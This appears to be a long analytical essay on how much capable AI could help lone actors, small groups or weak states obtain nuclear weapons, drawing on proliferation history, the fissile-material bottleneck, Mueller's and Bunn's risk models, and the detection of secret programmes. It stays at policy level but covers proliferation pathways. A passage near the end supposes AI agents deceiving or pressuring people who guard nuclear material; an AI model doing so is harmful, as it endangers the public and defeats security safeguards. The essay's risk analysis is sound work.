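In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a less experienced designer, attracted far more publicity. He was a third-year student at Princeton who, according to the *Princeton Alumni Weekly*, needed a good mark in a seminar on arms control taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Phillips wrote a paper on how a rogue group could build a small nuclear bomb. *Time* reports that he used only public sources and got an A, but that the government classified the paper.

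Phillips's mark is weaker evidence than Frank's verdict. Dyson was an eminent physicist, but he was grading a term paper, whereas Livermore had the staff and computers to check a design in detail. Phillips also produced an outline in months, while Dobson and Selden spent years on engineering. His case is better evidence of how much a motivated student could collect. It also shows that a collection of facts can be sensitive even when each fact is public, and AI can collect and combine scattered facts quickly and easily.

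*A tale of openness and secrecy*, an article in *Physics Today*, describes a group of physicists in Pennsylvania who worked through the pre-war research on fission and the official American history of the bomb project. The government had issued that history three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. By design, none of the physicists was an expert in the topics of their seminars.

Dobson and Selden drew somewhat different lessons from their success. Dobson believed terrorists with some luck and the right materials could easily build a bomb. Selden thought a terrorist group could do it only if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. He warned that the design is harder than people often claim, because there are "thousands of ways to do it wrong".

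### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) gave a more general version of Selden's caution. They argued that making these weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and by working with experts. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article based on the same research, they compared it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain, and which nobody teaches a child by handing over a list of instructions.

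Even the makers of the first atomic bombs underestimated how hard it would be to design one. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, because he thought the work would be too easy once the fissile material was ready. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

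The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Some of Europe's best physicists worked on the copy with Stalin's full support, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took longer still, although it had sent scientists to Los Alamos. Lack of skill was not the only possible cause of these delays because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated.

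Other comparisons come closer to separating skill from materials. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, describes the first tests by Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 and later ran the Nth Country Experiment. Its designers had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore was deliberately trying new designs and materials, so its failure shows that documents aren't enough for inventing a new weapon, but is weaker evidence about copying an old one.

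Pakistan would be the best example of lack of knowledge holding back a weapons programme if the details were certain. According to news reports that Dennis cites with caution, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis judges that this hardly sped up the programme, because Pakistani scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb. If that is right, people can have both the plans and the material and still lack the knowledge to use them.

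MacKenzie and Spinardi's boldest conclusion is that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If the designers all retired without training successors, their skill would be lost, and later generations would have to repeat much of the original invention. This is conceivable because the group is so small. Dennis estimates that even at the height of the Cold War there were only about 50 fully experienced American designers, each of whom took around ten years to train. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) builds on the idea and includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

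This only seems to contradict the Nth Country Experiment, because the two concern different kinds of weapon. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed made advanced, reliable weapons for a large arsenal, whereas a terrorist group could make do with a heavy, inefficient bomb that no army would accept. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research rules out a crude device put together "reasonably quickly" by people willing to take short cuts, and they think that South Africa to some extent did this. Their argument is therefore least reassuring about the kind of bomb that a weak actor would want. Dennis reaches a similar view about states, calling the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper.

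### Money without an organization

Rich states that failed to build a bomb are unlikely to have failed because they couldn't get physics textbooks. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, studied two such failures, Iraq and Libya, using years of archival research and interviews with scientists and officials from both countries. Both programmes were well funded, and both countries had foreign help, some of it from the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Asmussen notes in a Norwegian review of the book. Yet Iraq almost succeeded, while Libya never came close.

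Braut-Hegghammer attributes much of the difference to state capacity, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington where she presented the book. State capacity is a government's ability to get complicated things done, which depends on competent institutions as well as money. Iraq had scientists and could organize them to some extent, while Libya could buy equipment with its oil money but had few people who could use it. Dennis gives the example of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology and apparently promised Libya a complete system for making weapons. It is unclear who in Libya could have operated it, and the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill.

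Political will was probably lacking too. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* thought that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi were ambivalent about nuclear weapons and always put them second to preserving their regimes. The 1991 Gulf War ended Iraq's programme, so we can't be sure how it would otherwise have turned out.

In his 2012 book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans reports that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects that states launched after 1970 definitively failed, even though equipment and knowledge were spreading, and that the successful ones usually took far longer than expected. He argues that scientists and engineers do good work when they can follow professional standards, and that many rulers of developing countries defeat their own nuclear ambitions by unintentionally undermining those standards. In a 2012 interview with *The Diplomat*, he granted that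 export controls and inspections had also had an effect in recent years, but said the most important cause lay within the states themselves.

A Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of the book describes his main contrast. In China, Mao Zedong gave the bomb high priority but left the work to a gifted organizer, Nie Rongzhen, whose scientists tested a device after about half a decade. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb after India's test in 1974, and they failed. The examples are persuasive evidence that good management matters, but less persuasive as proof that it matters more than anything else. China and Yugoslavia differed in many ways, and a list of failed projects includes both incompetent programmes and ones that governments abandoned or enemies destroyed.

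Skilled people are also hard to recruit from abroad. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that successful programmes relied almost entirely on their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign laboratories, often under the cover of peaceful research. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would leave in large numbers for hostile states, but this never happened. Iran may be an exception. Dennis cites evidence from 2011 that it had brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

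Experts often say that the real barrier to building nuclear weapons is fissile material, not knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI companies, calls access to nuclear material the "principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor. The distinction is clear for a thief, because stolen material has already been produced, but a state that makes its own needs skill and organization to do so. Iraq had not made enough for a single bomb by 1991, partly because it had not solved the technical problems. A lack of know-how can therefore cause a lack of material, and an AI that helped with production would help overcome both.

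### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo that Amodei cites, is the closest thing to a test of what a private group can do. It had thousands of followers, including a number of science graduates, and assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a nuclear war and wanted weapons that could kill people on a mass scale.

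In 1993 the sect bought a remote sheep station in Western Australia, where its members looked for uranium. A senior member who often travelled to Russia made notes about the price of a nuclear warhead. As far as anyone knows, the sect never obtained a weapon or any fissile material. Even a rich find of ore would have been useless for a bomb without an enrichment plant, so the effort failed long before anyone's skill in bomb making could matter.

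Aum did try biological and chemical weapons. Its members repeatedly released what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have died. The anthrax they sprayed from a building in 1993 was a harmless strain. They had more success with sarin, for which they had a trained chemist, and killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in 1994, the year before the Tokyo attack. But the factory they built to make sarin by the ton never ran as planned, and the batch they used in Tokyo was impure.

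Aum had money, intent and enough skill to murder people, but not enough to kill on the scale it wanted. Its biological failures are the most troubling in light of AI, because the members had the equipment and were free to keep trying, and a patient expert adviser might have told them what was wrong. We should not draw too much from this one case, though, since Aum was an erratic organization under a delusional leader, and a better-run group might have done more with the same people.

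### What a capable AI could add

Explanation is the easiest kind of help to provide. Dobson and Selden took years to find, check and combine what the public literature contained. A capable AI that does not refuse could do much of this reading and calculation far faster, and for people with much less training. This would save some time for a state with good physicists, while a group without any would gain a new ability. The group would still have only a design on paper, which is where the Nth Country Experiment stopped.

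Finding errors is a more valuable service, as an episode from Iran suggests. Iranian engineers had the parts and instructions for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of the machines destroyed themselves. According to Carrigan, the cause was a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts, and finding it probably took weeks. She cites this as an example of missing tacit knowledge. But once the engineers had found the mistake, they could state it in a sentence, and an official described the problem on television.

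MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and much of the disagreement about AI is over how much of it cannot be. If most of the knowledge is merely unwritten, an AI could infer it or ask the right questions to uncover it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer experts' unstated rules from the decisions they make in particular situations, and express those rules as steps that help novices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that general-purpose AI can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge about biological and chemical weapons and can help people correct laboratory errors.

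This is harder to apply to nuclear weapons, because a model that learns from experts' decisions needs a record of them, and weapons designers' records are among the most closely guarded in the world. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study that also surveyed weapons experts, Bajema and Zarka (2025) argued more generally that AI at the time could act directly on a step in making a weapon only if someone had turned that step into data or automated it. Missing data is probably less of an obstacle now, because newer systems can reason their way to answers that nobody has published, but the physical work is still an obstacle. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices did better on difficult biology tasks when given an AI, but all of those tasks took place on a computer.

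If some skills have to be learned by practice, like riding a bicycle, an AI can coach the learner but cannot do the practising. Coaching may help a great deal where practice is easy, but in bomb making practice is often difficult. Dennis lists machining plutonium and enriching uranium among the skills that Americans had to learn by doing, and a group with stolen material for one bomb has very little to practise on. It also cannot test the finished weapon without using it up. The patient troubleshooting that Amodei fears in biology depends on being able to fail, learn why and try again.

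Over time, however, machines can take the place of tacit knowledge. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now anyone with modest training can do it with a machine. Bajema and Zarka think that technologies such as 3D printing could similarly extend AI's abilities into the physical world. An AI no longer has to teach a skill once it has been built into a machine. But the user still has to buy the machine, which costs money, and a supplier or an inspector may notice.

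An AI could give some help with planning and management. It could break a large project into tasks, keep track of hundreds of dependencies and point out when two teams' results disagree. It might even have told Saddam or Gaddafi which of their scientists' promises were unrealistic. But on Hymans's account, the trouble was usually that rulers interfered with the people doing the work, and seldom that they lacked a good plan. Such a ruler may ignore an AI's advice as readily as a minister's. The AI would also depend on what the staff reported, and people who fear being shot for a failed experiment have a strong reason to report it as a success.

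## A person or small group using AI to seek a nuclear weapon

States and sects that failed to build a bomb usually lacked several things at once, so their histories can't show what a capable AI alone would have changed. Two hypothetical cases make AI's effect easier to see. In the first, an engineer acting alone, with a steady salary, a workshop and a grievance, decides to destroy a city. In the second, ten people with the same aim have several million dollars, a few science degrees among them and no experience with weapons.

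Suppose the engineer and the group each have an AI that has the knowledge of an excellent physicist and never refuses to answer. It can advise them but cannot act. Responsible developers try not to offer such a system, so these cases give a rough upper limit on how much an AI's advice could help.

### A lone engineer and a group of ten

| Stage | What AI does for the engineer | What AI does for the group |
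|---|---|---|
| Forming the intent | Changes little | Changes little |
| Learning | Replaces a missing teacher | Replaces a missing physicist |
| Recruiting | Replaces a few helpers | Replaces one or two specialists |
| Obtaining fissile material | Changes little | Helps slightly |
| Building | Helps | Helps |
| Delivering | Changes little | Changes little |

Both cases begin with people who already want to destroy a city. An AI might feed their grievance, but so might a website, and people who want to commit mass murder won't necessarily choose a nuclear weapon. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, the political scientist John Mueller argues that even al-Qaeda put little effort into nuclear weapons. The official US commission on the 11 September attacks concluded that the group had tried to get them for at least ten years, but Mueller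 says the commission's only substantial evidence was a reported attempt to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993. The story came from a defector who had stolen from al-Qaeda, and others say the attempt never happened. A computer the group left behind in Afghanistan in 2001 showed a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for all its research on weapons of mass destruction.

A truthful AI would probably tell the engineer that his project was nearly hopeless and that other weapons were easier to get. This would make a nuclear attack less likely but might make a different attack more likely.

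AI helps the engineer most with learning. He would otherwise need a physicist to teach him and check his work, and he has no safe way of finding one. Al-Qaeda's leaders did find two Pakistani nuclear scientists, who reportedly talked with Osama bin Laden in August 2001. But Mueller points out that they knew about processing nuclear material, not designing bombs, so they probably had little useful to tell him. An AI trained on extensive material from both fields would be a better tutor than either man.

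Using AI in place of some recruits would save their wages and make a plot easier to keep secret. In *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, his 2008 testimony to the US Senate, Harvard nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn described a published scenario in which 19 people work for roughly a year. He thought this was probably more people than some crude bombs would take. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member has a 5% chance of giving the plot away during that year. A group of 19 would then keep its secret 38% of the time. If AI replaced nine of them, the remaining ten would keep it 60% of the time. However, AI can replace only the members who calculate and plan.

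Experts disagree about how hard it would be for a group that already had the nuclear material to build a bomb. According to a 1977 study for the US Congress, which Bunn quotes, "a small group of people" with no access to secret literature could potentially make a crude one. Mueller quotes two senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, who concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". AI has more to add if the physicists are right than if a small group could already do the work, but much of the difficulty would then be in exacting physical work, which advice makes easier without doing it.

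Delivery depends less on knowledge. Mueller expects a finished bomb to weigh a ton or more and to need skilled and utterly loyal people at its destination. An AI could help plan the journey, as it could for any heavy cargo, but could not supply the loyal people.

### Why fissile material is the narrowest point

Even if the engineer did everything else in the table adequately, he would have no bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. He can't make either in a workshop, however well he understands the process, so he has to get the material from someone who already has it. The group has to do the same, because a few million dollars does not pay for an enrichment plant.

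The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. One bomb takes several kilograms. Governments own or guard nearly all of this material, which is what stops a would-be thief. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium was in weapons or available for them. States without nuclear weapons had only about 4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, all under nuclear safeguards.

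Nuclear safeguards consist of inspection and accounting, and do not include armed guards. Each country protects its own material, and Bunn wrote in 2006 that security varied widely because there were no binding global rules. He also argued that the risk of theft depends little on the total quantity of material. A site with enough for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, since a thief needs only enough for one and will look for the weakest security. On this view, emptying a few badly protected sites does more to prevent theft than slightly reducing a huge military stockpile.

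Governments held four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016. According to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017), states spent billions of dollars over this period on cutting their use of highly enriched uranium, protecting nuclear sites and detecting smuggled material. The US broadcaster VOA reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency has since noted a decline in incidents involving nuclear material. This is consistent with better security, though reporting to the agency is voluntary and the decline may have other causes.

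Figures on "nuclear theft" often sound worse than they are. The IAEA's database contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control, but Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 359 were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Both totals include radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, which can injure people but cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

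Cases with material that might be usable in a bomb are much rarer. Bunn reported 18 confirmed seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium by 2005, and added that there were other thefts which the countries concerned would not confirm. A later count in Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* is lower, with 12 trafficking or malicious cases involving enriched uranium and two involving plutonium.

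No known case of stolen bomb material seems to have come close to a sale to a real buyer. Bunn explains that buyers and sellers each have reason to fear that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent. An AI could help the group of ten recognize a swindle, but it could not make a stranger trustworthy. Bunn also warns that competent thieves with buyers already waiting may be the ones nobody catches, so the known cases may make the black market look more hopeless than it is.

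Iran is currently a serious gap in the accounting of nuclear material. The IAEA's last estimate, from 13 June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, its most highly enriched material. The agency can't establish how much Iran has now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed that June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). This is not evidence that anyone has stolen the uranium, but the outside world might take longer to discover a theft.

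AI might help thieves indirectly, by helping them target the people who protect the material. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. They warn that AI and the vast amount of personal data now on sale could help adversaries deceive, harass or extort nuclear security staff. They deliberately left out uplift to weak actors and focused mostly on threats to nuclear forces. Still, their warning is why the table rates AI as a slight help to the group in getting material. A group with money and several members could do more with such data than a lone engineer could, but it would also leave its own data trail for investigators.

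### What weapons experts expect from AI

Bajema and Zarka spent a year asking people who work on these weapons about AI, through interviews, a survey of about 150 questions and a workshop. They published the study in September 2025 with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Most of the main nuclear questions drew between 20 and 42 answers. The study concluded that AI can speed up simulation, design and manufacturing in an existing programme but does little to help newcomers start one. The experts expected states with skilled staff and their own data to gain the most.

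Bajema and Zarka also complain that writers on AI and weapons focus on ability and neglect intent. They point out that people who want to kill can usually find conventional weapons that are easier to get and control. In the attempts model, a tenfold change in the share of people who try matters as much as a tenfold change in their chance of success, which supports giving intent equal weight.

Many of the experts remarked that a person who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably in no position to act on the answers. Someone who doesn't know the basics usually has other problems too, such as having no trained colleagues, laboratory or institution. AI can teach the basics, but it doesn't solve the other problems. This describes the engineer well but is less true of the group, which can buy some of what it lacks and whose members can progress beyond beginner level with a patient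 tutor over a year or two.

The study collected opinions, mostly from the United States and its allies, and there were hardly any real cases to check them against. The opinions were also about the AI of 2025. Bajema and Zarka thought that novices would struggle to tell a model's good answers from its plausible mistakes, but that difficulty has lessened as models have become more reliable. Their main point about nuclear weapons rests on how hard it is to get the material, which does not depend on the reliability of models.

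### One in a million or one in eighteen

Long before these AI systems existed, Mueller and Bunn each tried to calculate how likely nuclear terrorism was. A reply to the sceptics from Harvard's Belfer Center calls Mueller the most vocal of them. He lists twenty obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome in order to obtain fissile material, make a bomb and set it off. He gives the group an even chance at each one, which he considers heavily biased in its favour, and multiplies:

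(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

An attempt would therefore have slightly less than a one in a million chance of success. If the chance of overcoming each obstacle is one in three, which Mueller thinks somewhat more realistic, the overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion.

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Bunn supposes that two groups in the world are capable of a serious attempt and that each has a 30% chance of making one in a given year. This gives 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt follows one of four routes to a weapon or to the material for one:

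| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 20%. Bunn then assumes a 40% chance that the group can turn what it has acquired into a working bomb, and a 70% chance that it can deliver and detonate it:

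0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056

About one attempt in 18 succeeds. (The article misprints 0.05 as 0.5 in one line, but the result is correct for 0.05.) At 0.6 attempts a year, the risk is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. Bunn calls these inputs only "one plausible estimate", and shows that halving the chances of acquiring the material and of building the bomb lowers the ten-year risk to 8%.

Bunn's estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds is nearly 60,000 times the higher of Mueller's two estimates. Most of the gap comes from how finely each author divides the task, since their estimates for any one step are fairly close. Three hurdles at Mueller's even odds would give a success rate of one in eight, which is higher than Bunn's. Twenty hurdles would give Bunn's result if the chance of clearing each were 87%.

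Anyone who divides a task into more steps should assign each step a higher chance of success. If a group has a 50% chance of building a bomb, and we split building into designing and making, each half needs a chance of about 71% to leave the total unchanged. Mueller's 50% chance at each of twenty steps is therefore less generous than it looks. Bunn's model has the opposite weakness. His 40% chance of building a bomb combines recruitment, secrecy and many months of difficult work in one number, which is easy to accept without thinking about everything that has to go right.

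Neither author had much evidence for the inputs. Bunn's 20% figure for the black market is based largely on al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried it and failed. He counted between three and six known attempts of any kind in fifteen years, which would imply a 10 to 20% chance of an attempt per group per year. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With the lower figures, his model gives a ten-year risk of 11 to 21% instead of 29%.

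Downes and Hobbs object to estimating the probability of nuclear terrorism at all. They call it a "virtual risk", with too little relevant data for anyone to give it a meaningful probability, and compare it to an invasion by hostile aliens. They also object that modeling an attack as a fixed chain of steps treats terrorists like machine parts that fail at a steady rate, when terrorists can change their plans. For example, metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination and killed as many people as before. Downes and Hobbs would use the models to find out where experts disagree, but ignore the overall probabilities they produce.

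They slightly overstate their case. They describe expert estimates of the *annual* risk as ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two, a spread of nine orders of magnitude. But Mueller's one in three billion is the chance per attempt, and Bunn lists the book that gave the higher figure among estimates of the risk over a decade. The estimates still differ enormously, but part of the spread comes from comparing different quantities.

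Experience since then lets us reject the most alarming estimates. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that the chance of a nuclear explosion by terrorists in an American or European city was perhaps 20% a year. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis objected in *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), a post on his blog Arms Control Wonk, that this made an attack within twenty years virtually certain. He thought the annual risk was about ten times lower because fissile material is so hard to get. Nineteen years have passed without such an attack. If Garwin had been right, the chance of this would have been between 1 and 2%. On Bunn's figures it would have been about 50%, on Lewis's about 70%, and on Mueller's practically 100%. This is strong evidence against Garwin's estimate, but it does little to decide between the others.

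### What AI does to a chain of twenty hurdles

Suppose that AI raises the chance of success at five of Mueller's twenty hurdles from 50% to 90%. These would be the ones where knowledge and planning matter most. The chance of clearing all twenty becomes:

(1/2)^15 × 0.9^5 ≈ 18 in a million

With AI, an attempt is now nineteen times as likely to succeed, but the chance is still only about 1 in 55,000, an increase of less than two thousandths of a percentage point. If ten groups each made one attempt a year for fifty years, the risk of at least one success would rise from about 0.05% to 0.9%.

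In Bunn's model, if the same AI doubled the chance of turning the material into a working bomb, from 40% to 80%, the ten-year risk would rise by 22 percentage points, from 29% to 51%. An AI that instead brought two more groups up to the standard of the original two, without making any of them better at building bombs, would raise the risk to 50%. How much we should worry about AI advice therefore depends heavily on how likely we thought success was without it. A large uplift need not alarm someone who agrees with Mueller, but someone who agrees with Bunn should worry about even a modest one.

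### When one success makes the next more likely

Multiplying the twenty chances is correct only if the hurdles are independent, so that clearing one doesn't change a group's chance of clearing the next. They can't be entirely independent, because a group that has kept a secret, managed its money well and recruited good engineers has shown that it is competent, and competence will help it with the remaining hurdles.

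The effect can be very large. If 99 groups in every hundred have a 50% chance at each hurdle and the other has a 90% chance, the average chance at any single hurdle is still barely above 50%. But the stronger group has a 12% chance of clearing all twenty hurdles, which raises the average success rate across all the groups to about one in 800, more than a thousand times Mueller's figure.

AI could increase the risk more than the five-hurdle calculation suggests. Good planning, early detection of errors and sensible decisions about money help with almost everything, so an AI that provided them would improve a group's chances at many of the hurdles at the same time. If it turned one more group in every hundred into an outstanding one, it would double the overall risk.

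Clearing some hurdles makes others harder to clear, so a group's chance of success is lower than multiplying its chances of clearing each one would indicate. Recruiting another skilled worker makes the bomb easier to build but the plot harder to hide. Working slowly and carefully reduces mistakes but gives the police more time to discover the plot. AI would ease the first conflict if it let a group manage with fewer people.

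A group's chance of clearing every hurdle is no higher than its chance of clearing the hardest one, whether or not the hurdles are independent. If only one group in a thousand can get fissile material, then even with an AI that guarantees every other step, a group's chance of success is still one in a thousand. Mueller obscures this limit by giving every step the same odds, which treats obtaining the material as no harder than the rest.

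### An AI that does more than advise

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could help the engineer and the group more than the AI considered so far, which only gives advice. An agent able to run an organization could manage money, staff and schedules day and night, and could do the work of specialists who might have refused to help or revealed the plan. If agents raised the chance of clearing fifteen of Mueller's hurdles to 90% each, where the adviser did so for only five, about one attempt in 155 would succeed. If they did so for all twenty, about one in eight would succeed.

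The last few hurdles would be by far the hardest to overcome, since they include getting the fissile material. An AI agent might still make the material easier to get by deceiving or pressuring the people who guard it, more persistently and on a larger scale than a human criminal could. Guards and inspectors could use agents too, and they would know where the material was supposed to be.

A scientific discovery could weaken the barrier more. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that their conclusions could change if AI combines with robots that can do hands-on work, or begins to advance science by itself. The most worrying discovery would be a cheaper or smaller way of making fissile material, the kind of research that Bostrom advises against. Nobody knows whether physics allows a method that ten people could use. Even if it does, they would still have to build working equipment, supply it with uranium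 and run it for long enough without anyone noticing. A government would find each of these steps easier, because even a poor one has land, a budget and the power to keep visitors out.

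## Weak states using AI to build nuclear weapons in secret

A government that wants a bomb can try to make its own fissile material, and if it already runs a research reactor or a power station, it has some trained staff. A weak state's main shortage is of skilled people who can make a plant work and managers who can coordinate them. AI can help more with that shortage than with a terrorist group's lack of fissile material.

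Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has a 20% chance of producing enough material for a bomb and a 50% chance of turning that material into one, which makes 10% overall. If AI doubles the first chance, the overall chance rises to 20%. If a terrorist group's chance started at one in a million, doubling it would raise it to only two in a million.

A small country may have only one or two people who understand a particular process, and a project can stall if one of them falls ill or emigrates. An AI could do much of the advising and calculation that these people do. In a February 2026 talk reported in The Flat Hat's *AI Club hosts Professor Kaplow for talk on future of nuclear weapons*, Jeff Kaplow, a political scientist who used to analyse nuclear programmes for the CIA, said that a lack of engineering knowledge and research is one of the biggest obstacles to proliferation, and that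 AI could in theory fill the gaps. The talk drew on a chapter he wrote with Ryan Musto. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) suggests that in the worst case leading AI systems could rival a whole weapon design team within a few years.

If AI favours states with skilled staff, as the experts Bajema and Zarka consulted believe, it would have helped Iraq's nuclear programme more than Libya's.

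Replacing specialists with AI would also make a programme easier to hide. A state that recruits fewer foreigners and sends fewer students abroad gives other countries less to notice. AI companies might not see what the state was asking either. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, note that anyone can run an openly published model such as DeepSeek's on their own computers, where nobody else can monitor its use. They were worried mainly about terrorists, but a government could do the same and can afford more computers. They add that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no mandate to monitor AI models.

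### Finding a secret programme

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear sites. Before 1991 the inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme, much of which was at undeclared sites. Governments then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that agree to it.

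Inspectors and intelligence agencies concentrate on the production of fissile material, since it usually needs large buildings or releases detectable traces. Allison and Herzog explain that the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories and is much harder to see. Much of the work an AI adviser could speed up was therefore already hard for outsiders to observe, while the production plant remains exposed. Similarly, the political scientist Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that a hall of 3D-printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as a hall of ordinary ones. Heat probably led analysts to Kangson, a suspected enrichment site in North Korea.

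AI can also help detect secret weapons programmes. Pan and Cheng report that the US National Nuclear Security Administration has been developing tools to discover secret production, spot illicit purchases and follow research that might serve a weapons programme. Two American laboratories are building a model to look for anomalies in data from reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The model is meant to help inspectors check whether someone has diverted material. AI can also help inspectors review hours of surveillance video. In New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena*, the former US arms control official Christopher Ford says commercial satellite pictures and data analysis have made "impressive things" possible in open-source intelligence outside governments.

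Workers in a secret programme also carry phones, which add to what Shaw and colleagues call the "digital exhaust" that people leave behind. A phone can exchange as many as 200 pieces of data with a single mobile mast. An intelligence agency could use such data to find several hundred engineers who keep travelling to an unmarked building. Even so, the experts Shaw's team interviewed said that new technology is undermining a number of assumptions, including confidence that secret weapons programmes can be found.

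Secret nuclear programmes are hard to detect automatically because they are rare. Suppose that software examines 10,000 industrial sites, one of which hides a nuclear programme, and classifies 99% of sites correctly. It will probably flag that site along with about 100 others. Searching these is much easier than searching all 10,000, but someone still has to investigate them, and a government can refuse to let inspectors in. There are also few real nuclear programmes on which to train the software. Montgomery cites a trial in which machine learning searched news articles for signs of proliferation and failed to spot known cases. Montgomery adds that states can study published satellite pictures to learn which features reveal a site.

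### What the Khan network did for its customers

Before AI, the closest thing to nuclear expertise for sale was the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with centrifuge technology. Montgomery argues that the network slowed its customers down.

Khan had stolen centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans contained errors and gaps and did not explain the choice of materials or dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to use the plans. Montgomery quotes an estimate by the researcher Scott Kemp that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines by themselves. Iran and Libya inherited the same problems with even less industry to solve them. Iran realized that the design was poor, but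 did not manage to test a new one until 2009.

Khan's network also exposed its customers. They were buying the same parts, so an intelligence agency that identified one customer's purchases knew what to look for elsewhere. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. Three years later they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory, which made it possible to intercept the ship, the *BBC China*. Knowledge of the centrifuges also helped saboteurs attack Iran's enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer virus.

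North Korea did better. It picked a superior design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

Montgomery counts the episode as a success for nonproliferation, which seems too generous. Khan's technology has no doubt added to North Korea's arsenal, as Montgomery acknowledges, and Iran later built up its stockpile of highly enriched uranium. The poor quality of Khan's help may have delayed these programmes, but it did not stop them.

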